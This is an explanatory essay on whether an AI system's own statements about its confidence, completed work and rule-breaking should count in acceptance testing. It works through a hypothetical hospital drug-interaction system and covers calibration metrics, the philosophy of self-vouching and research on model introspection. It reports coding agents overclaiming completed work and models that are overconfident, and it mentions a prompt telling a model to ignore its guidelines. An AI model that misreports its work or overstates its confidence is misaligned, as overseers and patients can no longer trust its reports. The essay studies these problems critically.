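# Should an AI system's claims about its own reliability count in acceptance testing?

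## What does an AI system claim about itself, and what does an acceptance test decide?

Many AI systems make statements about themselves. For example, a chatbot may say it is 90% sure of an answer, or a programming system may report after finishing a job that every test passed. People who buy or approve such systems normally rely instead on an *acceptance test*, which determines whether a system meets stated requirements and may go into use. Whether the system's own statements should count in that decision is an open question, and it matters most where errors have serious consequences.

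Take a hospital that wants a system to answer pharmacists' questions about drug interactions. A pharmacist types in two drugs and a few facts about the patient. The system answers "safe together" or "not safe together" and adds a line: "95% sure". The purchasing committee sees that line throughout the demonstration, and one member asks whether it should count in the product's favour. (The hospital is invented, and so are all its numbers.)

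### Five kinds of self-report

A *self-report* is any statement a system makes about its own accuracy, ability or conduct. The hospital's system can make five kinds of self-report, and checking each kind requires a different fact.

The line "95% sure" is a *stated confidence*, which is the probability, in words or numbers, that one answer is correct. *A Decision-driven Methodology for Designing Uncertainty-aware AI Self-Assessment* (Canal, Leung and colleagues, 2024) treats it as an output separate from the answer, so a tester can score the two separately. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes stated confidence from the probability a model's calculations assign to the text of the answer, and both of these from hedging or refusing to answer. One of these signals can be accurate while another is not, and the pharmacist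 sees only what the model writes. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had twelve models score their effort, understanding and ability on each task as well as their confidence, to see whether the additional ratings would predict errors better.

A *success forecast* gives the probability that the system will complete, or has completed, a whole task correctly. Suppose the hospital has the system check forty prescriptions overnight. If each answer has a 95% chance of being right, and errors are independent, the chance that all forty are right is 0.95 to the fortieth power, or about 13%. A system can therefore be rightly confident in each answer and still be unlikely to get them all right. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) studies forecasts of this kind, including whether they improve as a model works through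 a task with many steps.

When the system writes "All forty prescriptions checked", it is making a *completion report*, a self-report of what it did. *Overclaiming* means reporting more accuracy, ability or completed work than the facts support. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower test, under which a system overclaims only if its final response asserts an action or a level of completion that the evidence in its own context contradicts. On that test, a system that checked thirty-one prescriptions and reported thirty-one has not overclaimed, even if it missed a lethal combination among them. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) also covers reports that overstate what the work achieved. In one of its cases, a coding agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed its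 branch and reported "Done". The agent had done those things, but it had pushed the branch to the main repository, while the request it was meant to update tracked a contributor's copy, so the work had not reached the place where the user needed it.

A *general claim of competence*, such as "I am good at tax law" or "I have a strong knowledge of drug interactions", doesn't specify a case or a number, so someone has to turn it into a prediction before it can be tested. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) describes the basic method, which is to ask a model how it would behave, measure how it does behave, and compare the two. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) added a control by asking the model the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". The general answers predicted the model's behaviour about as well as its answers about itself. A claim can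 therefore be roughly true and still give a hospital no information about how this product differs from its rivals.

The last kind of claim is the *report of rule-breaking*. The hospital might instruct the system to consult only the national drug reference, and the system might report that it answered one question from memory. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a model to produce such a report, called a "confession", after its main answer. In it, the model lists the instructions that applied, assesses whether its answer met each one, and notes any uncertainties. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and an admission does not lower the main answer's reward.

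A *maker's claim*, a statement about the system by the company that built or sells it, is different from all of these. The 98% accuracy figure in the brochure for the hospital's system is a maker's claim, and a customer can hold the company to it. US government purchasing relies a good deal on such claims. Under *12.402 Acceptance*, a clause of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (the federal purchasing rulebook), the standard terms assume that the government relies on the contractor's assurances that a commercial product conforms to the contract. This is generally appropriate for simple products, but complex products or critical uses may call for other procedures. *FAR Overhaul*, the revised text of the same rulebook, also lets an official accept goods on the contractor's certificate instead of inspecting them at the source. Doing so must serve the government's interest, and either a defect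 would cause only small losses or the contractor is likely, given its record, to do good work and correct bad work without dispute. The contractor's word counts because the contractor has a reputation to lose and a duty to put things right, and an AI system has neither.

An AI system's self-reports are easy to confuse with its maker's claims in a sales meeting. A salesperson who points to "95% sure" on the screen as proof of quality is treating a self-report as a maker's claim, although nobody has signed it. If the maker writes into the contract that answers marked 95% will be right at least 93% of the time, that is a maker's claim about the self-reports, and the hospital can test it.

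### The parts of an acceptance test

IEEE's *Acceptance Testing* describes evaluating a product against its specified requirements, from the customer's perspective and under the conditions in which it will be used. The hospital's acceptance test has six parts.

- *Requirement.* The system must identify dangerous interactions among the drugs this hospital prescribes. "Must be reliable" would not do, since no result could show that the system had failed it.
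- *Threshold.* It may miss at most 1 in 100 dangerous pairs. The committee fixes this number before it sees any results.
- *Sample of cases.* The hospital draws real questions from its own records. If the system misses none of 299 dangerous pairs, the committee can rule out a miss rate above 1 in 100 with 95% confidence; a few dozen pairs would prove very little. The maker must not have trained the system on these cases, a check that OMB, the White House budget office, also encourages US federal agencies to make.
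- *Operating conditions.* These are the users, inputs and surroundings in which the system will really work: here, night-shift pharmacists, abbreviated notes and the hospital's own records software. National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Department of the Air Force, describes operational tests on the same principle, with representative personnel in the planned environment.
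- *Judge.* Two senior pharmacists mark the answers against a reference. Neither the maker nor the system does.
- *Decision.* Someone with authority accepts the system, rejects it or accepts it on conditions.

The test is an *independent test* if the people who design, run and judge it gain nothing from a pass.

A self-report can enter this scheme in two ways. The hospital can require that the system's stated confidence be accurate, in which case the pharmacists mark the self-report like any other output. Or the committee can trust the self-report and let it replace some of the cases and some of the judging, because a system that reports high confidence seems to need less checking.

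The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains that testers struggle to generalise from particular tests of AI because outputs are hard to predict, small changes of input can alter them, and developers keep changing the system. Every answer comes with a stated confidence, even when no test covered the question. If that confidence were accurate, it would fill the gap that testing leaves, so the temptation to count it in acceptance testing is understandable.

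### Three decisions

The hospital has to decide whether to buy the system, whether to switch it on, and whether to believe its output on a given night. Different people make these decisions.

A purchasing committee makes the *procurement* decision; in a US agency, a contracting officer does. The evidence is the contract's requirements, the results of inspection and testing, and the maker's claims. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) tells agencies to state clear, specific requirements and ensure that the AI they buy is fit for purpose. Before acceptance, the buyer can easily undo the decision by refusing a product that does not conform. Undoing it afterwards is hard; under the standard federal terms for fixed-price supplies, for example, acceptance is final except for hidden defects, fraud and the like, although a warranty can add a right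 to repairs.

*Deployment approval* is a decision about a particular use, so a hospital could approve a product for its outpatient pharmacy but not for intensive care. The person who decides should be the one who is accountable for any harm. In US agencies, accountable officials accept the risk, but OMB requires an independent review first for uses that significantly affect rights or safety. Evidence from the place of use matters more for this decision than general evidence about the product. The hospital can withdraw its approval later, though by then the wards may depend on the system.

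*Operator trust* is the pharmacist's decision, which she makes afresh for each answer. She can draw on the answer, its stated confidence, her own knowledge and her past experience of the system. The National Academies study notes that users care less about tests in controlled settings than about whether a system performs as expected in operation, and what happens if it fails. Suppose a manual check costs $4 of her time, and acting on a wrong answer costs $200 on average. Skipping the check saves money on average only if 200 × (1 − *p*) is less than 4, where *p* is the probability that the answer is right, so *p* must exceed 98%. At 95% the expected loss is $10, so she should check. As Canal and colleagues point out, the stated confidence then needs to be accurate only near the threshold. If "60%" really means 50% or 70%, she should check either way, but if "99%" really means 90%, she will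 skip checks that she ought to make. If an answer proves wrong, she can disregard the next one, but the patient may already have swallowed the dose.

The hospital could also automate her rule through *selective operation*, in which the system acts alone when its stated confidence is above the threshold and sends every other case to a person. The stated confidence then controls what the system does, so errors in it affect patients' care.

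### Measuring stated confidence

Two properties determine whether a stated confidence deserves this role. *Calibration* means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are right. *Discrimination* is the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. The table shows ten answers from the hospital's system, with the pharmacists' verdicts. The squared gap is the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

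| Answer | Stated confidence | Right? | Squared gap | Recalibrated confidence | New squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | yes | 0.0025 | 80% | 0.04 |
| 2 | 95% | yes | 0.0025 | 80% | 0.04 |
| 3 | 95% | yes | 0.0025 | 80% | 0.04 |
| 4 | 95% | yes | 0.0025 | 80% | 0.04 |
| 5 | 95% | no | 0.9025 | 80% | 0.64 |
| 6 | 75% | yes | 0.0625 | 40% | 0.36 |
| 7 | 75% | yes | 0.0625 | 40% | 0.36 |
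| 8 | 75% | no | 0.5625 | 40% | 0.16 |
| 9 | 75% | no | 0.5625 | 40% | 0.16 |
| 10 | 75% | no | 0.5625 | 40% | 0.16 |
| Average | 85% | 6 of 10 | 0.2725 | 60% | 0.20 |

The system is overconfident. Of the five answers marked 95%, four are right (80%), a gap of 15 percentage points. Of the five marked 75%, two are right (40%), a gap of 35 points. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group, and a perfect score is zero. Each group here holds half the answers, so the ECE is (0.15 + 0.35) / 2 = 0.25. The result depends on how the tester groups the answers, which Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider one of ECE's weaknesses.

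The *Brier score* is the average squared gap, here 0.2725, and lower is better. Answer 5 alone accounts for a third of the total. It is a *false assurance*, meaning that the system reports that it is reliable and is wrong, and squaring penalizes such cases heavily. Exaggerating also doesn't improve the expected score. If the true probability of being right is *q* and the system states *p*, the expected squared gap is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is smallest when *p* equals *q*.

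The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets you would win, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the lower in 2, and the same in 10. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71.

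*Recalibration* adjusts stated confidence by a rule fitted to cases whose outcomes are known. Here the rule is to read "95%" as 80% and "75%" as 40%. ECE falls to zero and the Brier score to 0.20. AUROC stays at 0.71 because the order of the answers has not changed. The hospital fitted and scored the rule on the same ten answers, so it needs fresh cases to see whether the improvement is real. Ten answers are also far too few to judge calibration, since even a perfectly calibrated system would get at least one of five "95%" answers wrong about 23% of the time.

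Suppose a rival product marks every answer "90% sure" and gets 90 out of 100 right. Its calibration is perfect, with an ECE of zero. But every pair of answers is tied, so its AUROC is 0.5 and its confidence cannot separate good answers from bad. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same point about any constant confidence equal to overall accuracy. The hospital can expect ten errors in every hundred answers, but the pharmacist can't tell which answers are wrong, and any threshold she picks will have her check all of them or none.

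A third product also gets 90 answers right. It marks 80 answers "99%", of which one is wrong, and 20 answers "55%", of which nine are wrong. It is as accurate as the rival and almost as well calibrated, but a pharmacist who checks only the 20 answers marked "55%" will catch nine of the ten errors.

The Brier score can mislead a buyer here. The always-90% product scores 0.09, far better than the 0.2725 in the table, because it gets more questions right, even though its confidence line is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) recommends the Brier score as a fuller measure than ECE because it penalises poor discrimination as well as miscalibration. That advice holds for comparing two sets of confidences on the same answers. A committee comparing products of different accuracy also needs to see each product's accuracy and AUROC.

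Testers can score success forecasts with the same measures, using tasks in place of answers. Completion reports and reports of rule-breaking are usually plain assertions, so testers count the false ones. OpenAI, for instance, sorts its results by whether the model complied and whether it confessed. The dangerous results are those where it did neither.

### Three positions

The committee's first option is to decide that self-reports such as "95% sure" never count. It would then strike the statement from its file and judge only the answers, because the statement comes from the source whose reliability is in doubt. Smyth and colleagues argue for checking agents against records of what they did, instead of relying on their final answers alone. Someone who holds this first position would go further and give no weight to anything a final answer says about the agent's own reliability.

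The committee could instead count self-reports only after testing them. This treats a stated confidence like a reading from a new thermometer, which is worth little until someone has checked the thermometer against known temperatures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want every benchmark result to carry a calibration score, which would supply some of the data this position needs. The position's weakness is that a result from the spring, on one version of the system and one set of questions, may not hold on the wards in the autumn.

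Self-reports could also count as evidence in their own right, so that a system's claim to be "95% sure" would shift the committee's judgement a little before anyone had tested the claim. This view needs a reason to think that such statements follow the facts. For confessions, OpenAI argues that a model generally finds it easier to give a truthful account backed by evidence than to invent a coherent one that would get past the grader. OpenAI calls this a key assumption, and it proposes using confessions for monitoring and diagnosis, which is a much more limited use than accepting a product on the basis of them.

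## Can a source's own word show that the source is reliable?

Counting self-reports as evidence in their own right means taking a source's word about itself, and philosophers have long argued over whether anyone should. In his 1785 essay *Judgment*, the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid raised the problem about human reason when he objected to Descartes's attempt to prove that our faculties are trustworthy. Reid argued that anyone who follows such a proof must already trust the faculties they use to follow it. He compared this to settling whether a man is honest by asking him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* adds that asking is useless because the man would call himself honest whether he was or not.

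The American philosopher William Alston (1986) described this kind of circle in *Epistemic Circularity*. An argument is *epistemically circular* when you can accept its premises only by already trusting the source it defends. Suppose you want to show that eyesight is reliable. You collect many beliefs that people formed by looking, such as the belief that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, and you find that 97% of them were true. But you checked for the goldfinch by looking, and if you had used a camera, someone would still have had to look at the photograph. The argument is therefore epistemically circular, even though its conclusion is not among its premises, as it would be in an ordinary circular argument.

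Jonathan Vogel supplied the standard example in 2000. Roxanne's car has a fuel gauge that she has never checked, and she has no other way to find out how much fuel is in the tank. She reasons as follows:

1. The gauge reads "full".
2. So the tank is full.
3. So the gauge is right today.
4. (After ten days of this) The gauge has been right ten times out of ten.
5. So the gauge is reliable.

Jonathan Vogel's "Reliabilism Leveled" describes Roxanne, a driver who concludes that her fuel gauge is reliable after comparing its readings only with beliefs she took from the gauge itself. A broken gauge would pass that check just as well. A hospital would make the same mistake if it asked a drug-interaction system to mark its own answers and treated the number marked correct as evidence that the system is reliable.

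### Which step fails?

Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, argues that the problem starts at step 2, where Roxanne believes the gauge's reading without any reason to think the gauge reliable. He shows that it is hard to let her believe that the tank is full and block a later step instead, as some philosophers would prefer. If she is justified in believing that the tank is full, and she can see that the gauge reads "full", she can hardly stay undecided about whether the gauge is right. And if she is justified in believing that the gauge made no errors in ten days, it is hard to see why she should stay undecided about its reliability.

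If Barnett is right, a source's statements about itself are no less trustworthy than its other statements. Roxanne would not be justified in believing the gauge's fuel readings either. Similarly, before any testing, the hospital committee would have no good reason to rely on either "95% sure" or "safe together".

Other philosophers do allow a source to support itself. According to reliabilism, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer has no idea that the process is reliable. Roxanne's gauge is reliable, so a reliabilist has to accept step 2, and the rest follows. Vogel took this as a reason to reject reliabilism. Alston accepted the parallel result for eyesight, arguing that a circular argument can justify a belief as long as we don't need to establish a source's reliability before using it. James Van Cleve also defends such arguments, because he thinks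 that if we had to vouch for every source before trusting it, we could never begin, and scepticism would follow. Peter Markie holds that circular arguments fail only as a means of persuasion. The encyclopedia replies that nobody in the story doubts the gauge, and that Roxanne's reasoning still looks worthless even though she merely doesn't know whether the gauge is reliable.

I don't think a purchasing committee needs to settle this dispute, because even the tolerant views offer it little help. Alston concedes that a circular argument cannot rationally persuade someone who really doubts the source, and an acceptance test exists to answer doubts. He later observed that a crystal-ball gazer could offer the same defence, since crystal gazing, if reliable, would have a good record when checked by crystal gazing. Most importantly, the tolerance is meant for what Alston calls *basic* sources, such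 as perception and memory, where every good argument for the source has to rely on the source itself. A fuel gauge is not basic, because Roxanne could buy a dipstick, and neither is the hospital's system, because pharmacists can check its answers against a reference. A buyer comes closer to the situation Alston describes only when nobody can check a system's answers without relying on the system.

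### What a self-report is worth as evidence

None of this proves that self-reports carry no information. Asking a man whether he is honest would tell you something if dishonest men often said no. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the amount:

odds after the report = odds before × P(report if adequate) / P(report if inadequate)

Here an *adequate* system is one that meets the hospital's requirement. The fraction on the right is the *likelihood ratio*. If adequate and inadequate systems are equally likely to make a given report, the ratio is 1 and the report doesn't change the probability that the system is adequate.

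In an invented example, 100 of 200 systems are adequate, and 95% of the adequate systems and 90% of the inadequate ones say "I am reliable". Of the 185 systems that make this claim, 95 are adequate, so the claim raises the probability that a system is adequate from 50% to about 51%. The other 15 systems say they are not reliable, and only 5 of those are adequate, so an admission lowers the probability to about 33%.

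The admission moves the estimate by 17 percentage points and the self-praise by little more than one. The difference comes from how often each occurs, not from sincerity. Before the committee asks, its estimate is 50%, and the average of its possible later estimates, weighted by how often each occurs, must also be 50%. Self-praise occurs 92.5% of the time, so it can't move the estimate far. If every system praised itself, the praise would not move the estimate at all. Titelbaum (2010), in *Tell me you love me*, calls an inquiry that can support a claim but never undermine it a "no-lose investigation", and Roxanne's ten days of gauge-reading are an example.

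Repeating the question adds almost no evidence, because an inadequate system that claims to be reliable once will probably do so ten times. If the committee treated those ten claims as independent evidence, its estimate would wrongly rise to 63%.

To estimate the 95% and the 90%, someone must also take a sample of systems, find out by other means which are adequate, and record what each one says about itself. The rates apply to a new product only if it resembles the systems in that sample. A self-report can add to independent testing in this way, but its weight as evidence comes from the testing.

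### Admissions and trained modesty

US evidence law gives admissions special treatment for a related reason. Courts generally exclude hearsay, meaning out-of-court statements offered to prove what they assert, but Rule 804(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception for statements against interest. These are statements so damaging to the speaker's money, property or legal position that a reasonable person would have made them only if they believed them to be true. In Bayesian terms, the exception is based on the assumption that people rarely make such statements when they are false, which makes the likelihood ratio large.

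However, the exception applies only when the speaker is unavailable to testify, and in criminal cases a statement that exposes the speaker to criminal liability also needs corroboration. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court limited the exception to the remarks that actually incriminate the speaker, because people often mix damaging truths with convenient lies. Even when a statement meets these conditions, the rule only allows it to be heard in court, and the jury still decides whether to believe it.

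The legal reasoning about statements against interest doesn't transfer directly to an AI system, which has no money or liberty to lose. The value of its admissions depends instead on how its maker's training affects false admissions. If training discourages all admissions, the few that remain may be informative. OpenAI's confessions carry no penalty, so they are not statements against interest, and their value depends on whether the training actually rewards accuracy.

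A maker can also train a system to be modest regardless of the facts. The table uses invented rates to show how different kinds of training would change the committee's estimate, starting from even odds each time.

| Training | Adequate systems that say "I am not reliable" | Inadequate systems that say it | Probability of adequacy after "I am reliable" | Probability of adequacy after "I am not reliable" |
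|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most systems praise themselves | 5% | 10% | 51% | 33% |
| All makers train modesty | 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Mainly careful makers train modesty | 80% | 40% | 25% | 67% |
| Makers train self-reports to match test results | 5% | 80% | 83% | 6% |

If every system is trained to be modest, neither answer helps a buyer judge reliability. If mainly careful makers train modesty, and those makers also build better systems, an admission is evidence in the system's favor. A buyer who treated it as a warning would turn away the better products. Buyers would like the last row to apply, but they can't tell which row does from the system's words alone.

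### Reference and causation

In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) traces where models' statements about being conscious come from, and finds that training can shape what a model says about itself very thoroughly. The paper sets two conditions that a report must meet before it counts as evidence for what it reports. The *reference condition* is that the word "I" must pick out the system that produces the report. The *causation condition* is that the reported state must play a part in producing the report. If I play you a recording of someone saying that it is raining, you learn nothing about today's weather, however honest the speaker was, because today's weather had no part in producing the sound.

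Šekrst tested two families of small language models, Pythia and OLMo 2, whose developers had published intermediate versions. Šekrst gave forty test items to versions from 66 points in the models' initial training and from later stages of OLMo 2's training, sampled about 90,000 continuations, and counted phrases in the training text. The phrase "As an AI language model" never occurs in Pythia's training collection of 383 billion tokens (word-sized pieces of text). It occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in a collection close to the one used for OLMo 2's initial training, and about 2,664 times per billion in the example dialogues that developers chose for teaching OLMo 2 to act as an assistant.

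The early models mostly failed the reference condition. The initial OLMo 2 model produced 74% of its first-person statements about being an AI while continuing a story about a chatbot. The finished model did answer as an AI, but its answers depended on the wording of the prompt. When asked whether it was conscious, it answered no in 23 of 25 samples. When the prompt included an instruction to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it answered yes in 19 of 25. Asking for a single word with no hedging produced 15 denials and 9 assertions. Across a larger set of questions about inner life, denials rose from 58.8% to 92.0% when the prompt began with a statement that the model had no inner life.

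Šekrst concludes that nobody has shown that these reports meet the causation condition, which is a weaker claim than saying they fail it. The conclusion applies to denials as well as assertions. If a model learned from chosen examples to deny being conscious, its denial is not evidence that it isn't conscious, just as a system trained to be modest gives no evidence of faults by admitting them. The models had between 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial systems, and Šekrst acknowledges that larger models might behave differently.

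The reference condition applies almost unchanged to claims about accuracy. If the hospital's system outputs "I am 98% accurate on drug interactions", the figure may come from training text about an earlier version or a rival product. The committee needs to know that the claim concerns this version, connected to this hospital's records. This concern is real, because Blandfort and Pawar found that generic answers were about as predictive as self-descriptions.

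The causation condition becomes less strict here, because we can check whether a system is accurate but can't yet check whether it is conscious. Suppose the system states lower confidence when a question is long, and long questions happen to be harder. Its confidence doesn't come from inspecting its own reasoning, but it would still help the pharmacist find the wrong answers. A good record is enough for that purpose. But if the night shift types short questions about difficult cases, length no longer indicates difficulty, and the stated confidence becomes unreliable without warning. Knowing what produces a report therefore matters most when the hospital wants to rely on it outside the cases it has tested.

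The hospital could adapt two checks from Šekrst's proposed standard. First, the standard requires a report to stay the same when the framing of the question changes. The testers could tell the system in one run that it is an excellent pharmacist and in another that it often makes mistakes. If its stated confidence changes but its accuracy doesn't, the confidence is partly a response to the framing. Second, the standard requires evidence that changing an internal state, with the prompt held fixed, changes the report. The hospital probably can't alter the model's internal states, but it can disconnect the drug reference and ask the same questions again. If accuracy falls from 95% to 70% and the system still writes "95% sure", its stated confidence does not depend on its accuracy.

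### Can models observe their own states?

In *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (2023), Ethan Perez and Robert Long proposed a way to make self-reports more informative. Šekrst credits the paper with the most careful statement of what such reports would need. Perez and Long suggest training models on many questions about themselves whose answers researchers already know, while limiting any training that pushes the answers one way. They hope the models will learn to consult their own states and extend that skill to questions whose answers nobody knows. They would then check whether the answers are consistent across contexts and between similar models, and whether studies of the models' internals support them. The same method is easier to apply to claims about accuracy than to claims about moral status, because testers can keep producing new questions with known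 answers.

The method depends on whether models have any access to their own states. In 2025, Lindsey's experiments on Anthropic's Claude models gave some evidence that they do. A model's *activations* are the numbers it computes while processing text. The experimenter finds a pattern of activations that represents a concept such as "bread", adds it to the model's activations, and asks the model whether it detects an injected thought. The experimenter knows the answer, and nothing in the prompt reveals it. According to Šekrst, the best models succeeded about 20% of the time under favourable conditions, with almost no false alarms.

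*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeated the test on openly available models, including the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. At one setting, this model reported 10.8% of the injections and raised no false alarms. If the chance of an injection is 50%, a "yes" from such a model is nearly conclusive, while a "no" lowers the probability only to 47%. As with the admissions in the earlier example, the rare answer is the more informative one.

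The same experiments show that training can both create and hide informative self-reports. Before its assistant training, Gemma's answers reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there had been one, so they were worthless. In a different model family, OLMo 3.1, useful detection first appeared after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. This is a little surprising because, as Šekrst points out, people who choose between answers can't see a model's internal states. Preference training doesn't guarantee that reports will depend on those states, but it seems to have helped here.

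Training had also suppressed some of the ability, so Gemma's denials were partly a trained habit. When the researchers removed the internal pattern that drives Gemma to refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. If an injection is as likely as not, the chance that one occurred is 90% when the altered model says "yes" and 28% when it says "no". Its "yes" is a little less trustworthy than the original model's, but its "no" is much more useful.

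Other studies are less encouraging. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey of research on whether language models can monitor their own processing, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) call the ability to detect injected concepts fragile. They cite Song and colleagues, who tested models' knowledge of their own language abilities and reached a negative conclusion. Work by Li and colleagues suggests that models can report on only a small part of their internal activity. But Cash and Oppenheimer found that GPT-5 could describe how much weight it gave to different factors in a decision about as well as people can, which the older GPT-4o could not do. The ability may therefore be growing, and a negative result on an old model is weak evidence about a new one.

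Even a model with good access to its own states could mislead the hospital. If its training text wrongly claimed that two drugs are safe together, the system might be internally certain of this, report that certainty faithfully, and be wrong. Liu and colleagues likewise distinguish confidence that matches a model's internal uncertainty from confidence that matches its accuracy. Introspection could at best make a model's stated confidence match its internal uncertainty, and several of the studies they review found that leading models largely fail to do even that.

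## How well does stated confidence match accuracy on single answers?

Anyone with an answer key can compare a model's stated confidence with its accuracy, whether or not the model has any insight into its own workings. Three early papers established the approach that later research followed.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, measured confidence by the probabilities a model assigns to words rather than a number it writes. They gave Anthropic's models multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability of each lettered option. The largest models were well calibrated, but replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration significantly worse. For open questions, the model proposed an answer and then judged it true or false, with the probability of "true" taken as its confidence. The researchers also trained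 models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. After training on trivia, these predictions still helped identify which mathematics and programming questions a model could answer, but the probabilities were poorly calibrated on those questions.

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3 to write down its confidence next to its answers to elementary mathematics problems. The model stayed reasonably well calibrated when the type of problem changed. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues asked ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude for their confidence without this special training. Their stated confidence was usually better calibrated than their word probabilities, often with half the calibration error. Many commercial systems don't reveal their word probabilities, so asking is the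 only option.

### ConfidenceBench

Later work has found large differences between models. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, put 200 four-option questions to 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, three times each. The first author wrote the questions by hand, and the team keeps them private so that no model can train on them. There are 50 in each of four categories:

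- *Spatial reasoning*, such as where a marble ends up when someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug upside down on a table.
- *High-precision mathematics*, in which one rounding error leads to a plausible wrong option.
- *Word lookup*, such as the fifth word of a particular chapter of a Harry Potter book.
- *Unknowable questions*, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

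Each model was told to give an answer and a probability from 0 to 100, with 25 meaning a random guess. A model that guesses at random and always states 25% has an expected Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. Five of the 15 models scored worse, although each of the five answered more than half the questions correctly, because their high confidence in wrong answers hurt their scores more than their greater accuracy helped.

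The table shows five of the models and a human volunteer. The fourth column gives the Brier score each would have had if it had always stated its overall accuracy as its confidence. For accuracy *a*, this score is *a*(1 − *a*).

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
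| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate model but not the best calibrated, which is possible because calibration depends on the confidence a model states and not just on which option it picks. Its score of 0.103 came largely from getting more questions right. Claude Opus 4.6 got fewer right, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones more clearly, so it improved much more on the constant-confidence score. The volunteer improved on that score the most. Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence was no more useful than stating 69% for every answer, and Flash-Lite would have done much better by stating a constant confidence.

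Larger models generally beat smaller ones of the same generation, but newer models did not always beat older ones. Flash-Lite, the worst of the 15, is more recent than the Gemini 2.5 models. On the unknowable questions, the strong models tended to give 25% confidence but guessed right considerably more often. Such underconfidence is a safer error than overconfidence, though the result also suggests the wrong options were sometimes easy to spot.

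The ranking at the top is uncertain because the benchmark has only 200 questions. An accuracy of 76% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and asking the same questions three times does little to reduce it. The human score comes from one person, who had internet access and a minute per question. The benchmark is entirely in English and has no long answers or conversations. For the hospital, the most serious gap is at the top of the confidence scale. Its pharmacist should skip a manual check only when an answer is more than 98% likely to be right, and testing whether answers marked "99%" meet that standard would take a few hundred of them.

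### Difficulty, ownership and saturation

For *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions after publishing their analysis plan. On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. The gap depended on difficulty. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, where they got 58.6% right, and nearly all were underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

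The LifeEval test varies difficulty without changing the kind of question. The model receives a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official US life tables supply the true probability. On average, the models were overconfident at the one-year margin, stating 34.2% when the true probability was 9.6%, and underconfident at the 20-year margin, stating 80.5% when it was 92.0%. Psychologists have long known this pattern in people as the *hard-easy effect*. It appears whenever confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were much less prone to it. Their stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, compared with 0.48 for the other models.

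Models also express more confidence in an answer when it appears to be their own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six openly available models a question with an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The same answer appeared either as the model's earlier reply or as the user's suggestion. The models gave their "own" answers 18 percentage points more confidence on average, and 27 points more when they had to choose a phrase between "very low" and "very high" instead of a percentage. The researchers tested all four options of each question, so most of the answers presented as the model's own were wrong. Presenting the answer as the user's lowered ECE by 0.18 on average when the models gave percentages. A hospital's software could present a model's answer this way in a second request, without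 retraining the model.

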